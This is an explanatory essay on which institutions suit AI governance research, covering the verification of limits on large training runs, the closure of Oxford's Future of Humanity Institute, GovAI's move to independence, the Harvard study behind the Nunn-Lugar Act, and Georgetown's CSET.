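# Institutional Homes for AI Governance Research: Universities, Think Tanks and AI Companies

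## What the research involves and which fields it draws on

AI governance is the body of rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to research on them. The rules include companies' internal policies on when to release a model, national laws, and the few agreements made so far between states. Researchers in the field trained as computer scientists, political scientists, lawyers, economists or philosophers, and they work in universities, think tanks, AI companies and small non-profits. Few of these employers are used to hiring from all of these disciplines. Researchers disagree about which employers should house the work, and the answer depends a good deal on what the work involves.

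*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines one part of the field, technical AI governance, as technical analysis and tools that make governance possible, such as ways to measure what a model can do, track computing power or verify that a developer has complied with a rule. The paper distinguishes this work from AI safety research, which tries to make the systems themselves behave well. Safety research might produce a method that makes a chatbot refuse to help design a weapon, while technical AI governance might produce a way for an outside auditor to confirm that the company has left those refusals switched on.

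Plenty of AI governance research needs only one discipline. A political scientist can study how a legislature voted on an AI bill without knowing how neural networks learn, and a cryptographer can speed up a proof without knowing political theory. The harder case is technical-political research, whose conclusions depend both on how AI systems work and on how states, firms or publics behave. Most of the argument about where to house the field concerns this kind of research.

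### An example: limiting very large training runs

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The United States and China have not agreed to ban training runs above a certain size on their territory. At their September 2026 summit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for a slower pace of AI development, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

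Somebody first has to decide what to count. Regulators already use floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ of them. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting line at 10²⁶. The total for a run is roughly

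C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r the operations each can perform per second at its peak, u the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and t the time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of it. They cross the European line in 29 days and the American one in about 290.

A site with 10,000 such chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is also roughly the size below which satellites may stop finding data centres reliably, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. They compared eight proposed international agreements and split enforcement into three jobs: watching the chips at declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are feasible, partly because so few firms make the essential parts (ASML alone makes the most advanced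 lithography machines) and partly because an operator can, at worst, cut the power to a declared site. Enforcement is weakest at finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large, visible buildings. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train dangerous capabilities, the limit has to come down and the search has to cover smaller buildings.

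Declared sites raise a different measurement problem, because inspectors must learn what a run involved without taking the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human sources could start with little preparation. Without much more engineering research, a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors.

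Engineers also have to say whether the size of a training run is the right thing to limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a cap on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. It analyses a cap because, it says, nobody understands the dangers well enough to discuss restricting dangerous development directly. It also says that later agreements may need to cover further training after the main run, or the use of finished models.

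None of this settles whether a government would keep the bargain. That question belongs to international relations, the branch of political science that studies conflict and cooperation between states. In the simplest model of deterrence, a state gains by cheating when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

where p is the chance that others detect the secret run, G the advantage the run would bring if it stayed secret, and L the loss if they caught it. Cheating therefore pays whenever p is below G / (G + L). If gain and loss are equal, a detection rate a little over one half is enough to deter. If leaders believe that the first country to build some system will dominate the rest, so that G is ten times L, the rate has to exceed about 91%. Engineers can estimate p. The other two quantities depend on what leaders believe and on what their rivals are able and willing to do to them.

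Real bargaining is more complicated than the formula, which assumes that a deal already exists. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that cannot check on its rival may refuse any limit, since it could lose its strategic position by holding back alone. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, an objection that better power meters would not resolve. They also argue that the United States must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal.

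Inspections also raise legal questions about access. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a breach. They explicitly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. These obstacles are considerable, because private companies own many of the chips and have trade secrets to protect, and some data centres are in countries that would not have signed an agreement. Lawyers would have to settle whether a state consents to inspection in advance or case by case, which body appoints the inspectors, what they may copy, and what counts as a refusal.

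The wording of an AI agreement can reduce the technical work needed to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, and an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. Inspectors would then sometimes need only to show that a government had refused them access, which is far easier than detecting a hidden computation. Engineering choices also have legal effects, because a chip's design can determine how much power an inspector holds. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues warn that hardware able to report on a chip's workload could also permit far-reaching surveillance, and they suggest limiting it to voluntary verification.

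### Who produces what, and for whom

Technical AI researchers produce methods, experiments and software, mainly for one another and for the companies that build AI, and they publish at conferences such as NeurIPS. International relations scholars develop theories of how states behave and test them against historical or statistical evidence. They write mostly for other scholars, in journals such as *International Organization*. Think tanks write reports, briefings and recommendations for officials and legislators, who need them in plain language and before they make a decision. Some groups write for all of these readers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), for example, lists papers at NeurIPS and in *International Organization* alongside articles for the policy outlets Lawfare and War on the Rocks.

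### Beginnings, 2016 to 2018

GovAI grew out of the work of Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied why war has declined and how concern for reputation drives states to fight. It traces its origins to his Global Politics of AI Research Group, founded at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, founded at Oxford in 2017. The Oxford programme became GovAI in 2018, within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and left to become an independent non-profit in 2021. While still at Yale, Dafoe gave a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to the talk's announcement, the work must draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise".

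It began very small. In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published in May 2018, Dafoe counted "almost a dozen" people in the group. GovAI's annual report for 2018 lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, so the dozen presumably included some of the affiliates. Dafoe also thought that the field lagged AI safety by about two years. He based this on remarks people had made at a conference at Asilomar, in California, so the figure is only an impression, but his explanation for the lag is plausible: the first people to worry about advanced AI were AI researchers, who could start on safety at once, while social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology.

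The group studied the 1940s plans for international control of nuclear weapons. Dafoe's explanation of why nuclear weapons are an imperfect analogy for AI combines technical and political reasoning. Some steps in producing nuclear fuel make sense only for a country that wants a bomb, so inspectors know which sites to control. But a powerful AI system built for a harmless task can often perform a dangerous one, and the economic reward for building it is much larger than in the nuclear case.

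Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) sets out a research agenda that he first drafted in July 2017. He distinguished AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with how AI is built. The agenda has three parts. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. The second, AI politics, covers the conflicting interests of firms, governments, publics and researchers, including the risk of a race between states. The third covers the institutions people should build if they manage to cooperate. Dafoe called this part "ideal governance" in the agenda and "AI governance" in a talk and an interview. He compared the whole agenda to planning a city, where someone must know the price and strength of steel, someone must deal with developers and residents who want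 different things, and someone must draw up the plan.

A limit on training runs falls under all three headings, and Dafoe expected most projects to fall under more than one. For the technical landscape alone, he wanted expertise in AI, economic modelling, statistics, forecasting, the history of technology and neuroscience. GovAI also published a syllabus in 2018 for people moving between AI and international relations. Dafoe's agenda focused on extreme risks because he was writing for readers who prioritised them. A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, covered a wider range of work but found that the field's research programmes were unclear to both insiders and outsiders. It adds that much of the important work remains unpublished.

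### What the rules assume and what the tools can do

By 2024 governments were writing technical requirements into law. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) examined whether the tools for meeting those requirements existed. They read the EU's AI Act, two US documents (the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the 2023 executive order) and two sets of Chinese provisions, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. They identified requirements about data, computing power, models and outputs, and compared each with published research.

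One gap affects the training-run example. The EU and the United States both required developers of very large models to report them, but no method existed to verify whether someone was training one, so a regulator had to rely on the developer's word. Both jurisdictions also wanted evaluations of serious risks, but nobody had devised evaluations for many of those risks, and researchers doubted that the existing tests measured what they were meant to measure. The US order also called for ways to detect AI-generated content, but this proved difficult for text, images and sound unless the generator had added a watermark, a hidden signal that software can recognise.

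The comparison uses examples to show that particular clauses required more than the available tools could do, but it doesn't count how many did. It omits China's 2023 measures on generative AI for lack of space. The researchers, who also argued that governments employ too few technical specialists, presented it at a machine-learning conference. Soder's *Position Paper at ICML* summarizes it in a page for readers of interface, a European think tank, using the missing evaluations as its main example.

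Later work has produced designs for verifying training runs. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues describe two in their catalogue, which first appeared in July 2024 and was formally published in 2025. In the first, a sealed area of the chip could sign a statement of exactly which program it ran. In the second, a developer could save coded snapshots of the model during training, and a computing cluster trusted by both sides could check that the declared procedure leads from one snapshot to the next. The sealed-chip design needs unusually secure software that does not yet exist for current hardware. The snapshot design has to handle randomness in training and the size of the largest models. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still called for further research and testing. One of them, Jeffrey Ding, had written GovAI's 2018 report on China's AI strategy.

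There has been less progress on the other gaps. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues say that assessing some parts of AI systems is closer to an art than a science, and that thorough testing is expensive. They judge that the AI Act's provisions on detecting AI-generated media could not be met with the tools available at the time, and they list watermarks that withstand deliberate attempts to remove them as an unsolved problem.

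Their 33 authors come from nearly every kind of employer that might host this research. A host institution employs researchers, holds their grants and sets the rules they work under. The possible hosts are universities, such as Stanford and Oxford; established policy institutes, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security; AI companies, such as Hugging Face and Cohere, which both supplied authors; and new independent institutes with their own boards, which now include GovAI. Some people in the field would rather fund individuals, through fellowships that train them or place them in a government office or research group for a fixed time.

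## The view that universities obstruct this work

Much of the early research on AI governance came from the University of Oxford, and several of the people who built it up there came to think a university was a poor place for it. Universities tend to appoint people by discipline, judge them by journal articles and release money slowly. These critics argue that these practices especially harm research that crosses disciplines and has to keep pace with events. Their main evidence is the history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, nineteen years after it opened.

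Most of what outsiders know about that history comes from the institute's side. Sandberg (2024), who had worked at the institute since 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He calls his account an epitaph and warns that it is not unbiased. Ough (2025) interviewed the institute's founder and many former staff for *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes. The chair of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, declined to speak to him.

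### From three researchers to forty

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, founded FHI in 2005. His funding, enough for three years, was a small part of the more than £70 million that the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford. Bostrom wanted a few generalists to study large questions about humanity's future, including what might end it. For the first few years he had three salaried researchers. Sandberg recalls that they took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. The institute succeeded at this, producing 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007.

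Private donors later relieved much of that pressure. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities, made the institute famous. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was more than five times what Martin's school at Oxford had given between 2006 and 2014. The Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe started in 2017, grew into the institute's largest team. Shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Ough writes that it was by then larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

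Yet a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped it. This is the most persuasive part of the former staff's case. Academic centres commonly struggle because they lack money or applicants. FHI had plenty of applicants and a generous grant that left it free to choose its topics, so the obstacle to its growth was probably its relationship with its host university.

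### How the faculty's rules affected the work

Sandberg writes that senior hires at FHI were "nearly impossible to arrange" if their home discipline belonged to another faculty. Members of the wider faculty sat on FHI's appointment panels, which limited whom the institute could choose in its early years. This is a serious handicap for technical-political research, because a senior machine-learning researcher or scholar of international relations would have to satisfy philosophers, who have no particular reason to know who is good in either field.

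Bostrom, caricaturing the faculty's outlook, told Ough that it hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hires a replacement to teach the same subject. FHI, by contrast, expected to drop a topic once others had taken it up. But a teaching department needs someone to lecture on Aristotle every year, and it cannot easily plan around an institute that may want an economist now and a biologist in three years.

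The barrier was not absolute, since Dafoe, a political scientist, came in to lead a programme. FHI's doctoral scholarships also went to students of law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology, among other subjects. The difficulty was with senior posts, which matters because senior people usually set a group's agenda and supervise its junior researchers. Sandberg adds that the university's insistence on conventional academic careers made it hard to hire anyone who had not been a postdoctoral researcher at an elite university, and that this sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. This requirement would also count against someone who had learned about AI policy in a ministry or a company.

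Oxford's employment rules also made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. The short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people, but an institute staffed this way has to keep hiring to stay the same size.

Grant money also arrived slowly. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. This is a single grant, and people presumably remembered it because it was unusually bad. But the emails came after approval, so they can have done little to protect the university from a bad grant.

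Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI for about four years from 2011, remembers the paperwork differently. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly to explain what FHI wanted to do. Nearly all of it was possible if the institute followed a procedure it had been ignoring or told someone who needed to know. The administrator later worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped resolve a visa problem that had left a researcher's wife stuck at an airport.

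This is the best evidence against the former staff's general claim, because the rules were the same before and after the meetings began. But Ó hÉigeartaigh left well before the £13.3 million grant, and a procedure that works for a dozen people may fail for 40. He also accepts that by the later years both sides may have been too frustrated for such meetings to help. Smaller irritations had built up by then. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel.

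The most serious complaint about delay dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a forecasting project during the first wave. According to Sandberg, the institute's forecasting site reached 10,000 users a day and provided analysis to officials from several governments. Kulveit wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Ough reports that the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for software engineers from outside. The expansion never happened. Kulveit concluded that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and he worried that they would also be too slow for other risks that FHI studied.

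Nobody knows how useful the forecasts would have been. Other parts of Oxford moved quickly that year, and its scientists had a COVID vaccine in human trials by late April 2020. A medical faculty has long experience of running trials with outside partners, whereas a philosophy faculty rarely needs to pay software contractors. Kulveit's example is therefore stronger evidence against putting an applied project in a department with no experience of such projects than against universities as a whole. This is still a concern for AI governance, because someone who wants to build a tool for auditing models may need to hire engineers within weeks.

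### Journal papers and useful ideas

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". As the institute attracted money with fewer conditions, it had less need for journal papers, and the pressure on its staff to publish them declined.

Some of FHI's most influential work on AI governance would have counted for little in a philosophy department. FHI itself published Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, which did much to shape the early field, and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely cited report that followed an FHI workshop, also appeared outside the journals. A researcher who spent two years on such reports could help found the field and still have few publications that would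 count in an application for a philosophy post.

The faculty's preference has a purpose, though, since peer review exposes an argument to people who have no stake in it. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was of low quality, and possibly even harmful to the understanding of global risks. She objected in particular to its habit of treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers instead of studying the institutions that produce them all. That is a dispute about method, and other researchers rate the work highly. But when an institute's output consists largely of reports and private discussion, outsiders find it harder to tell who is right. Some staff worried about this themselves. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute in a shared document, and one entry warned that too much research was ending up in private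 Google documents and having little effect. (The former staff member who told Ough about the list thought that it had met the same fate itself.)

### The freeze and the closure

Many entries on that 2019 list concerned trouble with the administration, and some mentioned a hiring freeze, which began the following year. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" and said that the faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds starting in 2020. Ough, who dates the freeze to late 2020, attributes it to the university. The difference matters because an institute in a dispute with one faculty might be able to move to another part of the university, which would not help if the dispute were with the university itself.

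*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of Ough's account, reports that every former staff member he interviewed thought the measures were meant to throttle the institute's work. Several said that relations had worsened after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. No document from the faculty confirms these beliefs about its motives. The magazine discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest donor.

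Whatever its purpose, the freeze was bound to shrink the institute. If a researcher had joined on a three-year contract just before it began, that contract would have ended in late 2023. Staff occasionally negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly to this.

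In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had built FHI's two-year training programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Cotton-Barratt had not intended, and Bostrom believes this set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which was already in force. But it is good evidence about the years before, since Cotton-Barratt had no obvious reason to take the faculty's side and hoped the institute would improve.

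Sandberg concedes much of the point. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with its faculty. Staff misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take their messages, and the institute kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. He does not say that better diplomacy would have saved the institute.

Looking for a way out, senior staff discussed giving the management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also negotiated with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, which they suspect the philosophers of sabotaging. Even during the freeze, staff who could have left were reluctant to do so because they valued the Oxford name. That reluctance is hard to reconcile with the claim that universities only obstruct such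 work.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to an online mailing list in 1996, at the age of 23, because he had learned that a critic was about to publish it. In it he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email, though some of his staff disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact colleagues. When his colleagues asked the university about the institute's future, it would discuss the matter only with Bostrom, the suspended director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to his post.

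In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Some staff learned what this meant only in March 2024, when a university IT worker told the researcher Lewis Hammond that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

### What Oxford has not explained

In a short statement printed in the Oxford Times, a university spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. The spokesperson recognised FHI's contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Ough sent Oxford a detailed list of questions and received the same statement in reply.

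Bostrom says Oxford gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and told him the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. A shortage of administrators would be plausible in a faculty that had taken on an institute larger than itself, and it would explain some of the delays. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because a grant of £13.3 million could presumably have paid for more administrators, and nobody has said publicly why it did not.

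The email came to light about two years after the freeze began. A few months before the email surfaced, in October 2022, the business empire of Sam Bankman-Fried had collapsed. He was the cryptocurrency fraudster whose planned donations had excited many people at FHI. Both events came too late to have caused the freeze, but either could have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts in 2023. The only evidence that the email didn't have this effect is Oxford's denial, as Bostrom recalls it.

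The reasons for the freeze are even less clear. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, published around the time of the closure, notes that the faculty had never made them public. They might have concerned personnel, administration, funding priorities or the research itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether the faculty offered to lift the freeze on conditions that FHI refused, how much of the faculty administrators' time FHI took up, or whether the faculty objected to the work or only to how Bostrom ran the institute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who stayed to the end, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that FHI's death had been "over-determined", meaning that there was more than enough to cause it. He may well be right, but the surviving evidence is not enough to rank the causes.

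The faculty was probably not hostile to AI as a subject. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. Ough assumes the lab was meant as a replacement. If so, the faculty wanted AI research that was more like its own work.

### GovAI leaves in 2021

FHI's AI governance team, by then called GovAI, had left Oxford in 2021, during the freeze. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI said at the time that the move was prompted by its director, Dafoe, having the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told the group that he could not hold appointments at both, and that GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he held one at the university. GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit,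 with Dafoe as a co-leader.

The group, which did not mention the freeze, added that it had already considered setting up a non-profit because one would have much lower administrative overhead and could do a wider range of things. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so it had less to lose by moving than a laboratory would.

These explanations are compatible. A university centre that loses its director can usually look for another, and GovAI might have done so if it had been content at Oxford. But GovAI presumably could not have recruited one from outside while the faculty was blocking FHI's hiring. The dispute over Dafoe's appointment decided when GovAI left, and the administrative burden probably made leaving more attractive than replacing him. Sandberg leaves DeepMind out, so his account makes the departure look more like an escape than GovAI's does.

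Oxford's refusal of a dual appointment is not a clear example of obstruction either. Its reasons are not public, but a university has good reason to be cautious when an AI company employs the director of a centre that studies how governments should regulate such companies. GovAI faced the same concern once it was a non-profit. It had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts of interest, but it expected people with a clear conflict to withdraw from the relevant decisions, and it aimed for a board on which no sector had a majority. An independent body could accept the arrangement and manage the conflict. Whether it should depends on what researchers gain and lose by working inside AI companies.

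### How far the argument extends beyond Oxford

FHI and GovAI are closer to one case than two, because GovAI was part of FHI, belonged to the same faculty and worked under the same administrators. Both histories come mainly from people who left or lost their jobs. An institute that gets along with its university has little reason to publish a report on how it is administered, so the published accounts will tend to make universities look worse than they are.

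The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, offers a partial comparison. It opened in 2018 and used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good. It published widely in peer-reviewed journals and trained young economists who went on to universities such as MIT and Chicago. Ough cited it in his chapter as an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise. It has since closed, at the end of July 2025, and its website gives no reason. But it had operated throughout FHI's freeze with staff from several disciplines, so the faculty could evidently house mixed research when the results took a form it valued. FHI's experience is more relevant to the harder case of work that produces research agendas and policy reports.

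Some of FHI's difficulties would probably recur elsewhere. Most universities appoint senior academics through departments, and researchers have separately studied how disciplines judge work that falls between them. Many academics outside Oxford would also recognise the conflict between writing for journals and writing for people who need an answer soon. It is less clear that the freeze and the closure would recur. Particular people made those decisions for reasons they have not given, after years in which FHI, by its own account, had neglected its relationships with them.

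Anyone who claims that universities in general obstruct this work also has to explain why Oxford kept the institute for nineteen years, when it began with an odd subject and funding for three. Bostrom saw an advantage in the university's slowness. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, he complains of a thousand meetings, emails and rules, but adds that such an inefficient place has "spaces and hiding places" where fragile things can grow. A better-run organisation might have questioned much sooner why a handful of people were studying whole-brain emulation and the search for aliens. AI governance research also benefited from this shelter when it was new, but outgrew it once it had a large grant, dozens of staff and deadlines set by events outside the university.

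The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one many former staff draw. Putting a large, fast-growing and mostly non-philosophical institute inside a small philosophy faculty is risky, especially if its director has little patience for the faculty's procedures. Other parts of the same university may do better. According to the magazine version of Ough's account, Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin also funded and which spans the faculties. Sandberg's advice to anyone hoping to start another FHI also leaves room for a university. He recommends shielding researchers from its bureaucracy as far as possible, and adds that they should not ignore its politics.

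## The view that universities can host it if it is housed differently

AI governance research continued at Oxford after FHI closed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now trains doctoral students and employs postdoctoral researchers, some of them in the engineering department. It is one of several examples used to support a second view, that universities are a good home for this work if they put it in a suitable unit. Supporters of this view can accept nearly every complaint about FHI's relations with its faculty and still argue that a school of public policy or an engineering department would have coped better with an institute of 40 people.

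One argument for universities is that a tenured professor can work for twenty years on one problem, such as how to verify a limit on training runs, while governments change and donors lose interest. Universities also attract new students every year, and a doctoral student with one supervisor in computer science and another in political science may become the kind of researcher the field lacks. Academic freedom protects a professor whose findings embarrass a company or a minister. Officials can also cite a university study without seeming to take a company's side.

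But a centre does not get all of a university's benefits just by using its name. Permanence comes mainly from tenured posts, which departments usually control, and a centre that cannot admit doctoral students has to persuade a department to admit them. A group of researchers on two-year contracts may therefore share the university's reputation but have little of its stability.

### The Harvard study behind the Nunn-Lugar Act

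People who fund AI governance often look back to a university study from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. In *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991) warned that revolution, secession or civil disorder could break the central system of control and let weapons, material or expertise reach dangerous hands, and they recommended that the United States pay to help secure them. Ashton Carter was a physicist who directed Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs. He wrote it with Steven Miller and Kurt Campbell, both scholars of international security, and Charles Zraket, an engineer who had run MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US military.

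Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was already worried. He had met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow after the failed coup of August 1991. With Les Aspin, his House counterpart, he proposed spending defence money on securing the weapons and on humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support, many in Congress saw the plan as foreign aid, and they withdrew it on 13 November.

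Six days later David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, brought Carter to a meeting with Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, came too. Carter presented the findings, then stayed with the senators' aides to draft a bill. On 21 November he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President Bush signed it on 12 December. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* reports that the programme it created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

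Accounts differ on who paid for the Harvard study. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case review published by Open Philanthropy, quotes a Carnegie Corporation history in which Carnegie's money reached the project through grants to Brookings. Another account has Carnegie funding the study and doesn't mention Brookings, and Soskis's own summary also credits the MacArthur Foundation. Either way, the money came from private foundations, and Soskis could not establish whether Harvard would have supported the research without them.

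It is also uncertain how much the study mattered. In under two weeks several senators who had opposed the earlier plan changed their minds, which Nunn and Lugar called the most abrupt shift of opinion they had seen in the Senate. But in that time Nunn had also gained a Republican partner, and visiting Soviet officials and analysts had told senators how bad things were. The senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme before Carter arrived. One former member of the Harvard team recalled that Carter had not gone to the meeting to promote a particular programme, and that Nunn found several ideas he liked in the team's work. Soskis concludes that Congress might have passed a similar law without the study, though almost certainly later. The Soviet Union was weeks from dissolution, so a delay could have been harmful.

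The kind of unit that produced the study matters to the question of where to house research. The centre, now called the Belfer Center, is part of Harvard's Kennedy School, which trains people for government. Its researchers could put a physicist and a political scientist on the same project and brief senators before the study came out, without first passing a journal's peer review. Some also moved into government. Carter later oversaw the Nunn-Lugar programme as an assistant secretary of defence, and Perry became defence secretary.

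They could act quickly in 1991 partly because foundations had supported this kind of work for years. Carnegie had started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and MacArthur made seven grants to Brookings between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. Carter and Perry had met both senators repeatedly at Carnegie-sponsored events. This supports the claim that permanence is valuable, but much of the permanence came from the funders. A think tank was also a full partner in the research, so the case shows that a university centre can do such work, but not that a university is the best place for it.

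Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, opens his account of those grants with this story. He uses it to show only that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and he does not argue that the dangers of AI resemble those of loose warheads. The comparison is also weak because Carter's team studied weapons that would be much the same a year later, while a team studying the most capable AI models may have to revise its conclusions within months.

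### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The nearest modern equivalent is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which began in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC. According to Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the founders chose Georgetown over several other leading American universities.

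CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said that as an official he often had to make decisions about new technologies with less analysis than he wanted, sometimes because technologists and analysts did not work near each other. He wanted CSET to provide the analysis he had lacked. He praised the school's security scholars and its network of alumni in government, and he put the offices by Georgetown's law campus, next to the Capitol.

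His first colleagues included people who had worked on policy or strategy at OpenAI and DeepMind, a CIA analyst of Chinese science, a director of cyber policy at the Pentagon and a former chief judge of the US military's highest court. Few of them would have been obvious candidates for a post in a political science or computer science department, but CSET could hire them all at once within a university.

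CSET's current staff is similarly mixed. Its *Our Team* page listed 49 resident staff in July 2026, and seven non-resident fellows and affiliates. Eleven of the 49 had titles in data research, data science, software or machine learning. Most of the other researchers were analysts or fellows, and the list also included a translation manager, because CSET works with many Chinese texts. None of the resident staff had the title of professor.

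CSET produces reports, short briefs, translations, a newsletter and public data tools. Its Map of Science groups published research into clusters to show which topics are growing and where. Its Supply Chain Explorer shows who makes the parts and machinery behind advanced chips. One of its best-known recent reports examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by China's military and identified the companies that won them. Producing it required people who could collect and sort the records, people who could read them, and people who knew how the Chinese military buys equipment.

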